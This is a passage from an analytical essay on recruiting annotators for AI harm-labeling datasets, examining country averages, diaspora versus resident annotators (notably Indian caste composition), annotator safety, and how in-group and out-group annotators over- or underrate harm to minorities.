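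The regression alone only weakly supports that conclusion, because the country coefficient is the larger of the two, though less certain. The variances support it better, since people within a country differ from each other much more than countries do. But the 39.5% includes all differences between individuals, not just moral ones. The effect of Care is also modest, since a two-point gap on its five-point scale predicts a difference of only 0.28 in the rating.

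Recruiting annotators by moral outlook instead of country would not produce a consistent view either. For *D3CODE*, Davani and colleagues grouped annotators with similar moral scores into six clusters. On a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement, agreement within one cluster was 0.18, higher than within any region (0.09 to 0.14). But the members of another cluster agreed less with one another (0.07) than with people outside it (0.10).

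### From an average to one person

The "ecological fallacy" is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each of its members. Egyptians may, on average, rate comments as more offensive than Australians do, and a developer may hire an Egyptian annotator for that reason. But that annotator won't necessarily be stricter than a given Australian, and their labels won't necessarily show what Egyptians in general think.

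The D3 figures give a rough estimate of how often this inference fails. Average strictness differs by 0.49 points between the strictest zone (African-Islamic) and the most lenient (Confucian), while the standard deviation among annotators within a zone is about 0.64. Suppose a developer picked one person at random from each of these two zones and had them rate enough comments for their rating errors to cancel out. The person from the lenient zone would still be the stricter of the two about 29% of the time, assuming strictness is normally distributed within each zone, as in the model. Panels of three would rank the zones in the wrong order 17% of the time, and panels of thirty almost never would. A panel of two or three people is therefore too small to reliably detect the real difference between zones.

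Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether group membership helps a model predict individual labels. They used toxicity ratings from 5,002 Americans and a model that learned from each person's own ratings. To this model they added components shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and for comparison they built a version with people assigned to random groups. The real groups did not significantly improve predictions over either random groups or no groups. For men, for example, the prediction score (F1, out of 100) was 68.0 without groups, 67.7 with real groups and 67.6 with random ones.

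This is a hard test of whether demographics help, because once a model has twenty or so ratings from someone, knowing their gender adds little. A developer hiring annotators it doesn't know has no such ratings, and Orlikowski and colleagues grant that group attributes can still serve as base rates for a first guess about them.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing an annotator's age, gender, race and education helps a language model predict that person's ratings. They trained Llama 3, an openly available model, on about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 Americans, covering offensiveness, chatbot safety, politeness, intimacy and sentiment. The demographic information somewhat improved predictions of how annotators in the training data would rate new texts, but the gain was negligible for annotators the model had never seen.

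To explain the contrast, the researchers separated annotators with unusual profiles from those with common ones. Nearly all of the gain came from annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the data. The model had apparently learned to recognize those individuals by their profiles, and had learned little about how women or graduates rate texts.

These two studies are good evidence against treating one annotator as a sample of their group, but they cover only Americans, so they can't show how well country would predict a stranger's judgment. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite contrary 2023 work by Fleisig and colleagues, in which demographics improved predictions and a label identifying the individual made them worse.

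### Small averages and divisive items

An annotator's background can have a small effect on average but a very large effect on a few items. The multilevel model adjusts the ratings from a zone by the same amount on every item, so it measures whether people from that zone are stricter in general. Suppose two groups agree on 90 of 100 posts, but the first group rates five posts about religion two points higher, and the second rates five posts about sex two points higher. The groups' averages are identical, so the model would find no group effect. Their sharp disagreement on those ten posts would end up in the error term, which is the largest part of the variance in D3. Nobody knows how much of that error comes from culture rather than carelessness.

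Some evidence suggests that real disagreement is this uneven. In *Multi3Hate*, countries agreed on 78% of the memes about religion but only 61% of those in the LGBTQ+ category, where the United States and China agreed on just 42%, less than the 50% expected from coin tosses. The LGBTQ+ category covers only one of the fifteen topics (transgender people), so its percentages probably rest on about twenty memes. But in the much larger D3 dataset, comments that mention a religion, gender or sexual orientation also divided the regions more than other comments did, even those the researchers had chosen because earlier annotators disagreed about them. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that roughly a tenth of items would be called unsafe by only one quadrant of countries.

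Orlikowski and colleagues made a similar point about their own null result in 2023. The comments in their dataset were toxic in many different ways, and the researchers expect group membership to matter more for comments about the annotators' own groups. They cite earlier research in which LGBTQ annotators, for instance, tended to rate homophobic comments as more toxic than other people did.

Bui and colleagues also asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States why annotators in the two countries had labeled certain memes differently. About 54% of the explanations concerned sensitivity about minorities, social norms or cultural values, and only 10% concerned ambiguity. Asking bicultural people why two cultures disagree invites cultural answers, which weakens this evidence.

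One meme in the dataset has the caption "just in time for new year in cologne". The majority of German annotators labeled it hate speech, while the majority in each of the other four countries called it harmless. On New Year's Eve 2015, people in Cologne reported hundreds of sexual offenses, and the aftermath became a bitter national argument about refugees. Adding Germans to a pool of annotators would barely change the average rating over thousands of ordinary posts, but it could change the label on a meme like this one.

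## Annotators who left the country and annotators who live in it

A German who moved to Toronto in 2010 would have missed the 2015 New Year's Eve assaults in Cologne and most of the argument that followed, yet many eligibility rules would still count them as a German annotator. Nadia, the Egyptian applicant who has lived in Canada for twenty years, met four of the five rules compared earlier. Counting such people as local is a problem if diaspora annotators, who have origins in a country but live elsewhere, label harm differently from in-country annotators.

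Annotators who left a country will probably label harm differently from those who live in it. Emigrants are seldom a random sample of the country they left, and years abroad can change their values and what they know. Some can also give answers that would be dangerous to give at home.

### Emigrants in existing datasets

Many datasets already include diaspora annotators, often without much notice. The 636 people who judged images for DIVE were born in 50 countries, but all live in the United States or Britain. Saakyan and colleagues report that the CulturalFrames annotators have ten nationalities and live in 22 countries. At most ten of those can be home countries, so at least twelve annotators live abroad, possibly many more. CulturalFrames averages three annotators per image, so a single emigrant can be a third of a panel.

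D3 has the opposite problem because it records only where people live. An Egyptian in Toronto appears as a Canadian. D3 includes annotators in the United Arab Emirates, where most residents are foreigners, so some of the ratings that Davani and colleagues averaged for the Arab countries may have come from Indians or Filipinos.

The clearest case is *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (Liu, Samir and colleagues, 2025), a study of social norms. People from China, India, Iran and the United States read film plots from their own country and wrote down the norms involved, such as that it is immoral to have an affair while married. GPT-4 did the same. Other annotators from each country then rated how accurate each norm was, how specific it was to the culture, and whether it was a stereotype. Participants had to have lived in the country for at least five of the past fifteen years. But the recruitment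 platform only has workers in English-speaking countries, and none of the Chinese, Indian or Iranian annotators whose residence the paper reports still lived in those three countries.

| Culture | Where the people who wrote norms lived | Where the people who rated norms lived |
|---|---|---|
| China | 50% United States, 50% other English-speaking countries | 71% United States, 29% Canada |
| India | 78% United States, 22% other English-speaking countries | 83% United States, 17% Canada |
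| Iran | 88% United States, 12% other English-speaking countries | 100% United States |

The Chinese annotators moderately agreed with the norm that it is bad to work all the time, while GPT-4, when told to answer as a Chinese person would, mostly disagreed. Liu and colleagues take the gap as a sign that GPT-4 stereotypes Chinese people as content to overwork, and they point to young people in China who have pushed back against "996" schedules (9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week). They may be right, but the annotators all lived in North America, and some may have left China partly to get away from such schedules. The comparison can't show whether GPT-4 was wrong about people in China or only about people who had left. Similarly, four of the six Iranians who judged the norm that it is rude to marry a non-Iranian called it a stereotype. People who live in the United States have more occasion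 than most people in Iran to think about marrying a foreigner.

Liu and colleagues tried to reduce this problem with cultural priming, which means reminding people of one of their identities before they start. Annotators looked at five pictures, such as a flag, a landmark and a festival, and answered questions about them. The researchers cite psychological studies in which priming changed people's judgments, but they had no unprimed group, so it's unclear how much priming affected the annotations. Priming can only remind people of what they already know, so someone who left Iran in 2015 won't learn what Iranians have argued about since from a picture of Nowruz, the Iranian new year.

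### Who leaves

*The Other One Percent* (2016), by Sanjoy Chakravorty, Devesh Kapur and Nirvikar Singh, describes a "triple selection" of Indian emigrants to the United States. According to Columbia Business School's report on a lecture by Kapur, India's social system first gave higher education to a small group who were "urban, educated, and from high/dominant castes". Competitive exams then picked some of them for technical training, and American immigration policy favored people with those skills. Singh says in UC Santa Cruz's *Success of Indians in the U.S. showcases importance of education* (2017), "They were not coming from poverty." About 68% of Indian-born immigrants in the United States have a college degree.

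The effect on caste is very large. Indian surveys and official records group castes into broad categories. Scheduled Castes are the Dalits, whom other Hindus once treated as untouchable, and Scheduled Tribes are indigenous peoples. Other Backward Classes are other groups the government considers disadvantaged, and the General category is roughly everyone else. The next table compares Pew Research Center figures for India with a 2024 survey of 1,206 Indian Americans reported in *How Indian Americans Live* (Badrinathan, Kapur and colleagues, 2025).

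| Caste category | India | Indian Americans |
|---|---|---|
| General or upper caste | 30% | 46% |
| Other Backward Classes | 35% | 5% |
| Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes | 34% | 3% |
| No caste, or does not know | not given | 46% |

If researchers picked five people at random in India, they would have an 87% chance of getting at least one person from a Scheduled Caste or Tribe. With five random Indian Americans, the chance would be 14%. The second figure is probably somewhat higher in reality, because the 46% who named no caste must include some people who have one. If they resemble those who named a caste, the chance rises to 25%.

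Earlier figures show the same pattern. WGBH (2019), a Boston broadcaster, cites a University of Pennsylvania estimate that in 2003 only 1.5% of Indian immigrants were Dalits or from other lower castes, and more than 90% were from high or dominant castes. In *Social Realities of Indian Americans*, Badrinathan, Kapur and colleagues (2021) report that 83% of the Hindus who identified with a caste in a 2020 survey placed themselves in the General or upper category, and 1% were Dalits. They urge caution because only 293 people gave a caste, and others may have preferred not to disclose theirs.

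Emigration hasn't skewed every group's share, since Muslims were 14% of the Indian Americans surveyed in 2024, about the same as their share of India's population. A pool of diaspora annotators could therefore include a fair number of Muslims and almost no Dalits, and a researcher who checked only religion would think it was balanced.

The region emigrants come from also matters. Telugu and Tamil speakers from southern India dominated the wave of emigrating technology workers that began in the 1990s. In Pew's survey, 35% of people in the South thought it very important to stop men from marrying outside their caste, compared with 82% in the Central region. Annotators drawn from that wave could easily make India look more relaxed about marriage between castes than it is.

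According to srajagopalan, in *Kamala Harris, Usha Vance, and the twice-born thrice-selected Indian American elite*, many in the Indian elite also had political reasons to leave after 1965. Universal voting rights had mobilized poorer Indians, affirmative action had opened up places the elite used to fill, and the economy was stagnant. If this is right, a developer who asked Indian Americans about a post mocking students admitted through caste quotas would be asking some people whose parents had left partly because of those quotas, which could directly affect how they label the post.

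How emigrants differ from the people who stayed depends on the country. Most Indian emigrants left by choice, and moving to the United States took money or qualifications. Where a government drives people out, the diaspora may overrepresent its opponents and persecuted minorities. An Iranian who fled the religious police will probably judge a post about headscarves differently from the average person in Tehran, though it's hard to say by how much. To correct for emigration, researchers therefore have to find out who left each country and why, rather than apply one general adjustment.

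Annotators who live in the country aren't a representative sample of its people either. The *JuICE* and *LLMs as Cultural Archives* annotators were mostly students and graduates, and anyone who labels English text online in India has had more schooling than most Indians. The fair comparison is between emigrants and the residents whom researchers would hire. These two groups may be fairly similar in class, though they could still differ widely in caste. Nobody can check this because the harm datasets don't record caste.

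### What changes after people leave

Acculturation is the change in people's habits, values and sense of identity as they live in a new culture. Because of it, Saakyan and colleagues distrust current residence as a guide to a recent immigrant's culture. It is also a reason to distrust birthplace as a guide for someone who left decades ago.

The 2020 survey of Indian Americans suggests that some parts of immigrants' identity change much more than others with time abroad. Among immigrants who had been in the United States for ten years or less, 54% chose "Indian" as the best description of their background. Only 21% of those who had been there for more than 25 years did, and most of the rest preferred "Indian American". The share who called being Indian very important to them differed less between the two groups, falling from 50% to 42%. Among Hindu immigrants, identification with a caste didn't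 vary with length of stay, but it was less common in the next generation, at 34% of Hindus born in the United States compared with 53% of those born abroad.

These figures compare different people at one point in time, so they can't show that anyone changed. The immigrants of the 1980s included many relatives of previous immigrants, while those of the 2000s were more often software engineers. Some of the difference between earlier and later immigrants may already have existed when they arrived.

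Comparisons with people in India have the same difficulty. Only 22% of Hindu Indian Americans attend religious services weekly, compared with 50% of Hindus in India. Migrants may become less religious, less religious people may be more likely to migrate, or temples may be farther away in the United States. Muslims also attend less often in the United States (51%, against 70% in India), but slightly more of them pray every day (71%, against 66%), so distance from a mosque seems a better explanation for them than a loss of faith.

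One question in the 2024 survey comes closer to a judgment about harm. Badrinathan and colleagues asked about new rules against caste discrimination, and 67% of noncitizens, 75% of naturalized citizens and 83% of citizens born in the United States supported them. But 18% of noncitizens said they didn't know, compared with 8% of the American-born. Among those who gave an opinion, support was 82%, 86% and 90%, so about half of the gap between noncitizens and the American-born came from uncertainty, not from a steady shift in values as people settle.

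Migration can also turn a member of a majority into a member of a minority. Hindus are a large majority in India and a small minority in the United States, where half of Indian Americans reported some form of discrimination in the past year. In the 2024 survey, around 80% of Hindu respondents agreed that the 2017 white supremacist rally in Charlottesville showed a growing threat to minorities in America. About two-thirds agreed that a 2024 speech by India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, showed a growing threat to minorities in India. Among Muslims, the figures were closer, at 80% and 75%. The comparison is rough, because one event was a speech and the other a rally where counterprotesters were violently attacked. But it fits the idea that people notice a threat more readily when it's aimed at a group they belong to. A Hindu in New Jersey has experience of being in a minority that a Hindu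 in Gujarat may lack, and may or may not apply that experience to Muslims in India.

The question about Modi's speech also shows how much an annotator may need to know. He had called Muslims "infiltrators" and warned that the opposition would take Hindus' land and *mangalsutras*. Survey respondents learned who had said this, when and about whom, and that mangalsutras are wedding necklaces. An annotator would see a post about infiltrators and necklaces without that context. Someone who followed the election would recognize the reference at once, but others might think the post was about burglary.

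Other knowledge lasts much longer. Indians can often guess a person's caste from a surname, a dialect or a diet, as srajagopalan explains, and people don't forget how to do this when they emigrate. When Usha Vance's husband joined the Republican presidential ticket in 2024, people on message boards and Twitter used such clues to argue over her family's caste. An emigrant who left thirty years ago might miss a nickname that appeared last spring but could probably still recognize an insult based on what a caste eats.

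How much emigrants miss of what happens at home depends on how closely they keep in touch, which varies a great deal. In 2024, 71% of noncitizens talked to friends or family in India at least once a month, and 77% had watched Indian films or television in the past month. Among naturalized citizens the figures were 56% and 64%. A third of naturalized citizens had not visited India in the past year, supported an organization there or kept in monthly contact with anyone. Badrinathan and colleagues also gave everyone a three-question quiz about Indian politics, and 22% of the foreign-born got at most one answer right. This is weak evidence against diaspora annotators, because the questions covered basic civics and history, such as who India's first prime minister was. Nobody gave the same quiz to people in India for comparison, and many Americans did badly on a quiz about their own country.

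Researchers could ask annotators who left the country how often they read news from it or talk to people there. The answers would probably be a better sign of whether an annotator knows the latest insults than the date they left.

### Birthplace, residence and nationality

An annotator's current country should help predict their ratings if migration changes how people judge harm, but their country of birth should predict them better if early life matters more. Saakyan and colleagues tested this by fitting their multilevel model several times, each time using a different fact about annotators to assign them to a cultural zone. The table gives the AIC of each version. Lower is better, and values are comparable only within a column.

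| Fact used to assign a zone | PRISM | DIVE | NLPositionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no zones in the model) | 59505.8 | 84658.1 | 5273.4 |
| Country of birth | 59498.5 | 84650.6 | |
| Country of current residence | 59501.6 | | 5278.5 |
| Country of longest residence | | | 5277.7 |
| Nationality | | 84665.1 | |
| Birth and current residence combined | 59517.4 | | |

In PRISM, the birthplace version of the model did best, but the residence version also improved on the model without zones. The birthplace version leads the residence version by 3.1 points, which by the usual conversion (*e* raised to half the difference) makes it about 4.7 times as well supported. That is modest evidence, partly because most people presumably live in the zone where they were born, so the two versions treat most annotators identically.

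The version that combines birthplace and residence is the most relevant to migrants, because it gives them groups of their own, such as people born in Catholic Europe who live in an English-speaking country. It had the worst AIC of all because the extra parameters improved the fit too little. Based on the published figures, adding residence to the birthplace version takes 15 more parameters and raises twice the log-likelihood by 11.2, while 15 useless parameters would raise it by about 15 on average. Adding birthplace to the residence version takes 16 more parameters and raises it by 16.2, which is also about what chance would produce. So once the model included either birthplace or residence, the other added nothing detectable. But with about 1,300 annotators spread over 23 combinations, some groups of migrants must have been tiny, and the model could have missed a real difference.

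A more basic limitation of PRISM is that each annotator rated only their own conversations, so an Indian in London and an Indian in Delhi never judged the same text. If people born in different places bring up different subjects with a chatbot, their ratings will differ even if they would agree about any particular reply.

DIVE avoids that problem because its annotators rated shared images. Adding birthplace improved the model, while adding nationality made it worse. Because everyone in DIVE lives in the United States or Britain, this is largely a comparison of two ways to classify immigrants. Someone who was born in India and became British counts as Indian by birthplace and British by nationality. The better fit with birthplace suggests that naturalized citizens still rate images a little differently from people born in their new country. But birthplace didn't improve a model that already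 included ethnicity, age and gender, so the difference may reflect what it's like to be South Asian in Britain, for example, rather than values immigrants brought with them.

For NLPositionality, adding zones based on either longest residence (p = 0.34) or current residence (p = 0.58) did not significantly improve the model. Saakyan and colleagues read the slightly lower AIC for longest residence as support for using it. That reading is hard to accept because nearly all of the annotators were in one zone, and the data don't really favor either measure.

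Their advice to use birthplace or longest residence is still sensible for sorting annotators into zones when nothing better is available, but a developer who is hiring faces a different question. None of these analyses compares emigrants with residents of the same country on the same items. Nadia's birthplace may predict her average strictness slightly better than her address does, but she may still not know what a new Egyptian insult means. The birthplace rule also counts someone who left Cairo as a baby as Egyptian and excludes emigrants' children born abroad. In the 2024 survey, 38% of Indian Americans had been born in the United States.

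### What an annotator risks

One post in CREHate wishes Uganda well for "fighting back against violent homosexuality". Eleven of 15 annotators from secular, self-expressive countries labeled it harmful, compared with only one of five from secular countries that score toward survival values. None of them was a Ugandan national. Gay Ugandans have the most at stake, and Ugandan law punishes gay sex with life imprisonment. A gay man in Kampala who joined an annotator pool as a member of the target group would have to trust a foreign company with information that could put him in prison. A gay Ugandan with asylum in London could answer much more safely.

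In discussing the study's limits, *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) argues that members of a group are usually well placed to judge whether a text harms it, but notes that members of a seriously persecuted group may not be able to identify themselves and annotate safely. Recruiting emigrants is an obvious solution, and may be the only one for some groups, though the paper doesn't propose it.

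Labels can endanger annotators, as can the demographic form. An annotator who marks a president's speech as hateful has recorded a political opinion. If annotators fear that someone may trace their answers, they may call such speech harmless, and the dataset will then miss the harm while the label looks like a sincere judgment. Adding more residents would make this worse if they all have the same reason to be afraid.

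Living abroad reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. In 2024, 48% of Indian Americans had a spouse, parent, sibling or child in India. Emigrants from harsher states may worry about what could happen to relatives, or whether they can go home for a funeral. Some emigrants also fear other members of the diaspora. WGBH describes a 2018 survey of South Asians in the United States in which more than half said they feared being outed as Dalits. The sample wasn't representative, as Badrinathan and colleagues point out, so the survey is weak evidence of how common the fear is. But it's plausible that a Dalit engineer with an upper-caste Indian manager would keep quiet about caste, and in 2020 California sued the technology company Cisco over alleged caste discrimination of this sort. The few Dalits in a diaspora annotator pool may therefore be hard to identify, even in California.

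Fleisig and colleagues suggest a way to collect less personal information from annotators. They trained a model to predict how offensive individual Americans would find a comment on a scale from 0 to 4. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.79 points both when it had each annotator's full demographic profile and when it had only their race, the kinds of social media they used and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem. Researchers may therefore be able to drop many intrusive questions and lose little accuracy. This helps less with persecuted groups, because race was one of the three remaining questions, and police could also pick out a group from any harmless-looking answers that let a researcher do so.

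There is also a strong case for choosing residents, because they live with the consequences. If a model trained on these labels lets through a rumor that starts a riot, or deletes a villager's complaint about a local official, people in the country suffer for it. An emigrant who labels too strictly or too leniently will rarely notice the results. Emigrants may also judge current politics by past conflicts. Someone who fled a government twenty years ago might label any praise of its successors as harmful, including the ordinary opinions of residents who voted for them.

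The weight these arguments deserve depends on the item being labeled. If a post uses new slang to mock a politician, residents know more, so there is no particular reason to include emigrants. If a post calls for the arrest of a banned sect, the in-country annotators who can speak freely are mostly people outside the sect. Emigrants from the sect may have outdated knowledge or be unusually bitter, but without them the pool has nobody from the target group.

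### A direct comparison

A study could settle much of this by having emigrants and residents from one country label the same posts. For India, researchers might recruit people who have never lived abroad, people who emigrated in the past five years and people who left more than fifteen years ago. Each group would need a similar mix of caste, religion, education and home region, since otherwise differences between the groups would mostly reflect what kinds of people emigrate. All annotators would read the posts in the same language, receive the same pay and be told to label according to their own views.

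Based on the variances in D3, a study of about 170 residents and 170 emigrants who each rated forty posts would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.2 points on D3's 0-to-4 scale. For comparison, the African-Islamic zone and the English-speaking countries differ by 0.30. The same study could also detect a gap of 20 percentage points on a single post, such as 50% of residents and 70% of emigrants calling it harmful, if the researchers chose the post in advance.

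The choice of posts matters at least as much as the number of annotators. Some posts should depend on recent events or slang, some on older knowledge such as caste surnames, and some on values alone. After rating each post, annotators should explain in a sentence what it refers to. A short briefing might fix the problem if emigrants differ from residents only on posts they misunderstood, but it won't if they understand the posts and still disagree.

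Even a well-matched comparison would leave some doubt about whether people changed after they left or had always been different. A visa lottery could reduce that doubt, and in some years the United States has chosen at random which applicants get H-1B visas for skilled workers. If winners and losers labeled the same posts several years later, any systematic difference would be an effect of winning, and mostly of moving. The comparison would understate the effect of moving, since some losers try again or go to Canada, and the result would apply only to the sort of people who seek such visas.

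Some groups would be hard to find in sufficient numbers. Only about 2% of respondents in the 2024 survey, some two dozen people, said they were Dalits, so researchers would have to recruit through community organizations, which attract people with strong views. For a group like gay Ugandans, nobody could safely recruit those who still live in the country. Researchers could compare recent emigrants with those who left long ago and look for a trend, but they would have to guess whether it extends to people who never left.

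## When majority annotators judge harm to minorities

A pool made up entirely of residents can still leave out the people a post attacks, because most residents usually belong to the country's majority. Majority annotators sometimes underrate harm to minorities, which is the usual worry, but American studies have also found many cases where they overrate it, and for some groups overrating is more common.

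### Missed harm and amplified harm

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had 828 people in the United States judge 6,822 posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Mexican, Muslim and LGBTQ people, and women. Three annotators from the group a post was about (in-group) and three from outside it (out-group) rated each post from 1 (benign) to 5 (extremely toxic). The researchers counted anything above 3 as toxic.

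Missed harm occurs when out-group annotators see no harm in a post that in-group annotators find harmful. Amplified harm is the reverse. The two groups disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Amplified harm was the more common mistake overall and for posts about Black people, LGBTQ people, women and Jews. Missed harm was more common for posts about Asians, and the two mistakes were closer to balanced for posts about Latinos, Mexicans and Muslims.

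The 27.5% probably overstates how much group membership matters, since any two panels of three people will often disagree. Agreement in *ModelCitizens* was modest, with alphas from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ people to 0.47 for posts about women, and about 40% of the posts count as toxic. If those alphas apply to yes-or-no labels and each panel votes by majority, two panels picked without regard to group would disagree on very roughly 18% to 26% of posts. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, also cites a study in which annotators were inconsistent with their own answers about a quarter of the time.

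If annotators disagreed at random, they would miss harm about as often as they amplified it, so a clear surplus of either mistake suggests a real difference between in-group and out-group annotators. But the in-group labels may come from few people. The demographic percentages that Suvarna and colleagues published are consistent with about 30 Asian and 32 Black annotators, and 90% of the Jewish annotators were men.

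Outsiders can err in either direction because they must judge both what a post means to a group and how much its members would mind. An annotator who doesn't recognize an insult, or who thinks a stereotype is flattering, will see too little harm, while one who knows that people often attack the group, but not how its members talk among themselves, may see too much. Calling a racist post harmless is also more embarrassing than calling a harmless post racist, so an unsure annotator has a reason to label a post harmful. Suvarna and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that Americans may have become especially sensitive about women, LGBTQ people and Jews.

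A developer who expects outsiders only to miss harm could therefore make its labels worse. If it labeled a post harmful whenever one of three annotators voted "harmful", it would catch more of the harm that outsiders miss in posts about Asians, but it would also add to the harmless posts about Black people that the dataset already labels toxic.

*ModelCitizens* is limited evidence of how majority annotators would judge posts on a real platform, for two reasons. Out-group annotators aren't necessarily from the majority, since a Black Christian is an out-group annotator for a post about Jews, and posts about women aren't about a minority. The posts are also artificial. The researchers took 2,520 statements from Toxigen, a set of statements about minorities written by a language model. They then had GPT-4o invent hostile and friendly Reddit conversations around them, which added 4,302 items.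 Machine-written statements probably contain little of the recent slang that outsiders would miss, so outsiders might miss more harm in real posts.

### Judging attacks on one's own group

In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 136,000 labels that some 8,000 annotators gave to posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. The annotators had marked each post as hate, not hate or maybe, and had reported their age, gender, race, religion, sexuality and other traits. For each trait, the researchers compared how annotators with and without it labeled posts aimed at people who have it.

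They measured how often the two sides' labels differed, which they call prevalence, and how lopsided the differences were, which they call intensity:

intensity = (cases where the in-group saw more hate − cases where it saw less) ÷ all cases where the labels differed

If the labels differ in 30 cases out of 100, and the in-group saw more hate in 20 of those 30 and less in the other 10, prevalence is 0.30 and intensity is (20 − 10)/30, or 0.33. An intensity of 0 means the differences cancel out.

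Giorgi and colleagues expected people to be more sensitive to attacks on their own group. They found a detectable difference for 16 of 29 traits. Annotators who shared the targeted trait saw more hate for ten of these and less for six, and the intensity of the difference was mostly within 0.25 of zero. The researchers call this a "mild tendency", which may overstate it, since a split at least as uneven as ten to six would occur about 45% of the time if both directions were equally likely. A few groups, including transgender people, older people and Mormons, did differ strongly from other annotators when judging posts about themselves.

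Groups that researchers usually recruit together also differed in how much hate they saw. Across posts about all kinds of targets, transgender women and people who identified as gay tended to see more hate than other annotators, while lesbians, transgender men and non-binary people tended to see less. A developer who advertised for "LGBTQ annotators" could therefore get stricter or more lenient labels depending on who replied. Men generally saw less hate than other annotators, but they saw much more in posts about gay people (an intensity of 0.74). Most men are straight, so this looks a lot like amplified harm.

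Older work had already found mistakes in both directions. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) compared how three pools of Americans rated the same 25,500 news comments. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and a control pool was neither. The overall differences were small. The control pool's odds of rating a comment toxic were 4% lower than the LGBTQ pool's and about the same as the African American pool's. The control pool's odds of seeing a threat were 29% lower than the African American pool's, but its odds of seeing an insult were 7% higher.

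The pools differed far more on some individual comments. One commenter remarked that a news story had failed to mention that the killer was black and the victims white. All five African American annotators rated this toxic, and none of the five control annotators did. Another commenter sarcastically guessed that people would call a white gunman "mentally ill" and not a terrorist, and the ratings were exactly reversed. A third comment came from someone who feared for the gay members of their family. Four of the five control annotators rated it toxic, but no LGBTQ annotator did.

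Goyal and colleagues picked these examples from the 100 comments that most divided each pair of pools. With five people per pool, chance alone will produce some splits like these, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern. Among comments where the pools' average ratings differed by at least one point, 71% mentioned an identity group, compared with about 50% of those with equal averages.

### Unfamiliar insults and familiar ones

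The simplest explanation for missed harm is that outsiders don't recognize the insult. This probably explains the Cologne meme, which most annotators in four countries called harmless. The comment about the killer's race also depends on a hint, and a reader who has never been the target of such hints might take it as a complaint about sloppy reporting.

It's hard to find evidence of how often annotators miss harm because they don't understand a post. The invented conversations in *ModelCitizens* provide a rough test, because a surrounding conversation should help an annotator who doesn't understand a post on its own. Adding a conversation reduced missed harm for posts about Asians and LGBTQ people, but missed harm rose on average across the eight groups. Either incomprehension isn't the main cause, or these conversations didn't supply the knowledge that out-group annotators lacked. Researchers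 could find out by explaining a term to these annotators and having them rate the same post again.

People may also stop noticing an insult because they hear it often. Giorgi and colleagues found that teenagers and young adults generally saw less hate than other annotators, while middle-aged and older people saw more. They suggest that young people are used to the language of social media and have become desensitized. That's plausible, but nobody measured how much abusive language the annotators had read, and young people differ from older ones in many other ways.

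Repetition could affect members of the target group too. Someone who has heard an insult many times may shrug it off, or may know better than outsiders what tends to follow it. If shrugging it off is common, some of what researchers count as amplified harm is harm the in-group has learned to tolerate. A developer who treats the in-group's labels as correct would then train the model not to flag that harm.

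### Prejudice

There is better evidence that prejudice leads annotators to miss harm. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 Americans rate 15 posts, five of them anti-Black, and fill in questionnaires about their beliefs. One measured racist beliefs, meaning denial that racial inequality exists or resentment toward minorities.

Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white annotators 3.59, and the two groups didn't detectably differ in how racist they found the posts. Beliefs mattered much more than race. Annotators with more racist beliefs rated the posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51, so beliefs account for about 26% of the variation between annotators. Race accounts for about 1%, and would account for only about 2% if the sample had been half Black instead of 13%. Sap and colleagues found a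 weaker link between beliefs and ratings in the same direction when 173 people rated a larger set of 571 posts.

Part of this result is circular. One of the anti-Black posts reads "Where is white history month?" Someone who believes that racial inequality is a myth is unlikely to find that question racist, so the questionnaire and the ratings partly measure the same opinion. This doesn't make the result wrong, but a developer who used it to reject annotators with such beliefs during recruitment would come close to choosing the labels in advance.

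Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, studied a less overt kind of prejudice. They asked 857 Americans how friendly, helpful, violent and intelligent a typical member of each of eight groups was: women, immigrants, Muslims, Jews, African Americans, gay people, communists and liberals. Participants then marked which of 56 posts from Gab, a lightly moderated social network, were hate speech. Earlier annotators had disagreed about every one of these posts.

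People gave fewer hate labels to posts about groups they rated as less intelligent, which was the researchers' measure of competence. Each additional point on the eight-point scale went with about 3% more labels, or about 23% more from the bottom of the scale to the top. Ratings of warmth (the other three traits) had no detectable effect. The researchers suggest that people tend to ignore attacks on groups they look down on.

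Alternatively, people may rate their own group as more intelligent and also be more alert to attacks on it. The statistical model's only predictors were competence and warmth, so it can't distinguish this explanation from prejudice against other groups.

In a second study, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues seemed to find the reverse. Eighteen trained research assistants labeled 27,665 Gab posts, and the researchers estimated stereotypes from how closely words for each group are associated with words for competence in ordinary English text. Posts that mentioned groups stereotyped as more competent were less likely to be labeled as hate. The researchers think trained annotators may look out for the usual targets of hate. A simpler explanation is that people on Gab write worse things about the groups they despise. The second study is weak evidence against the first because its differences could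 come from the posts, whereas everyone in the first study judged the same posts, so the differences had to come from the annotators.

Stereotypes about competence don't explain the pattern in *ModelCitizens*, however. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite psychological research which found that Americans tend to see Asians as competent and low-income Black people as incompetent. If these stereotypes were the main influence, outsiders should be quick to notice harm to Asians and slow to notice harm to Black people. Suvarna and colleagues found roughly the opposite. Perhaps the view of Asians as successful makes attacks on them look less serious, but none of these studies tested that.

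### Reclaimed words

Annotators who lack knowledge of a group can also overstate harm, most obviously with reclaimed slurs, which some members of the group use among themselves to express friendship or pride. In the image study by Wang and colleagues, one prompt contained the n-word. Every non-Black annotator who judged the resulting image labeled it unsafe, and every Black annotator labeled it safe. This is only one image, but a majority vote in a mostly non-Black pool would have overruled every Black annotator.

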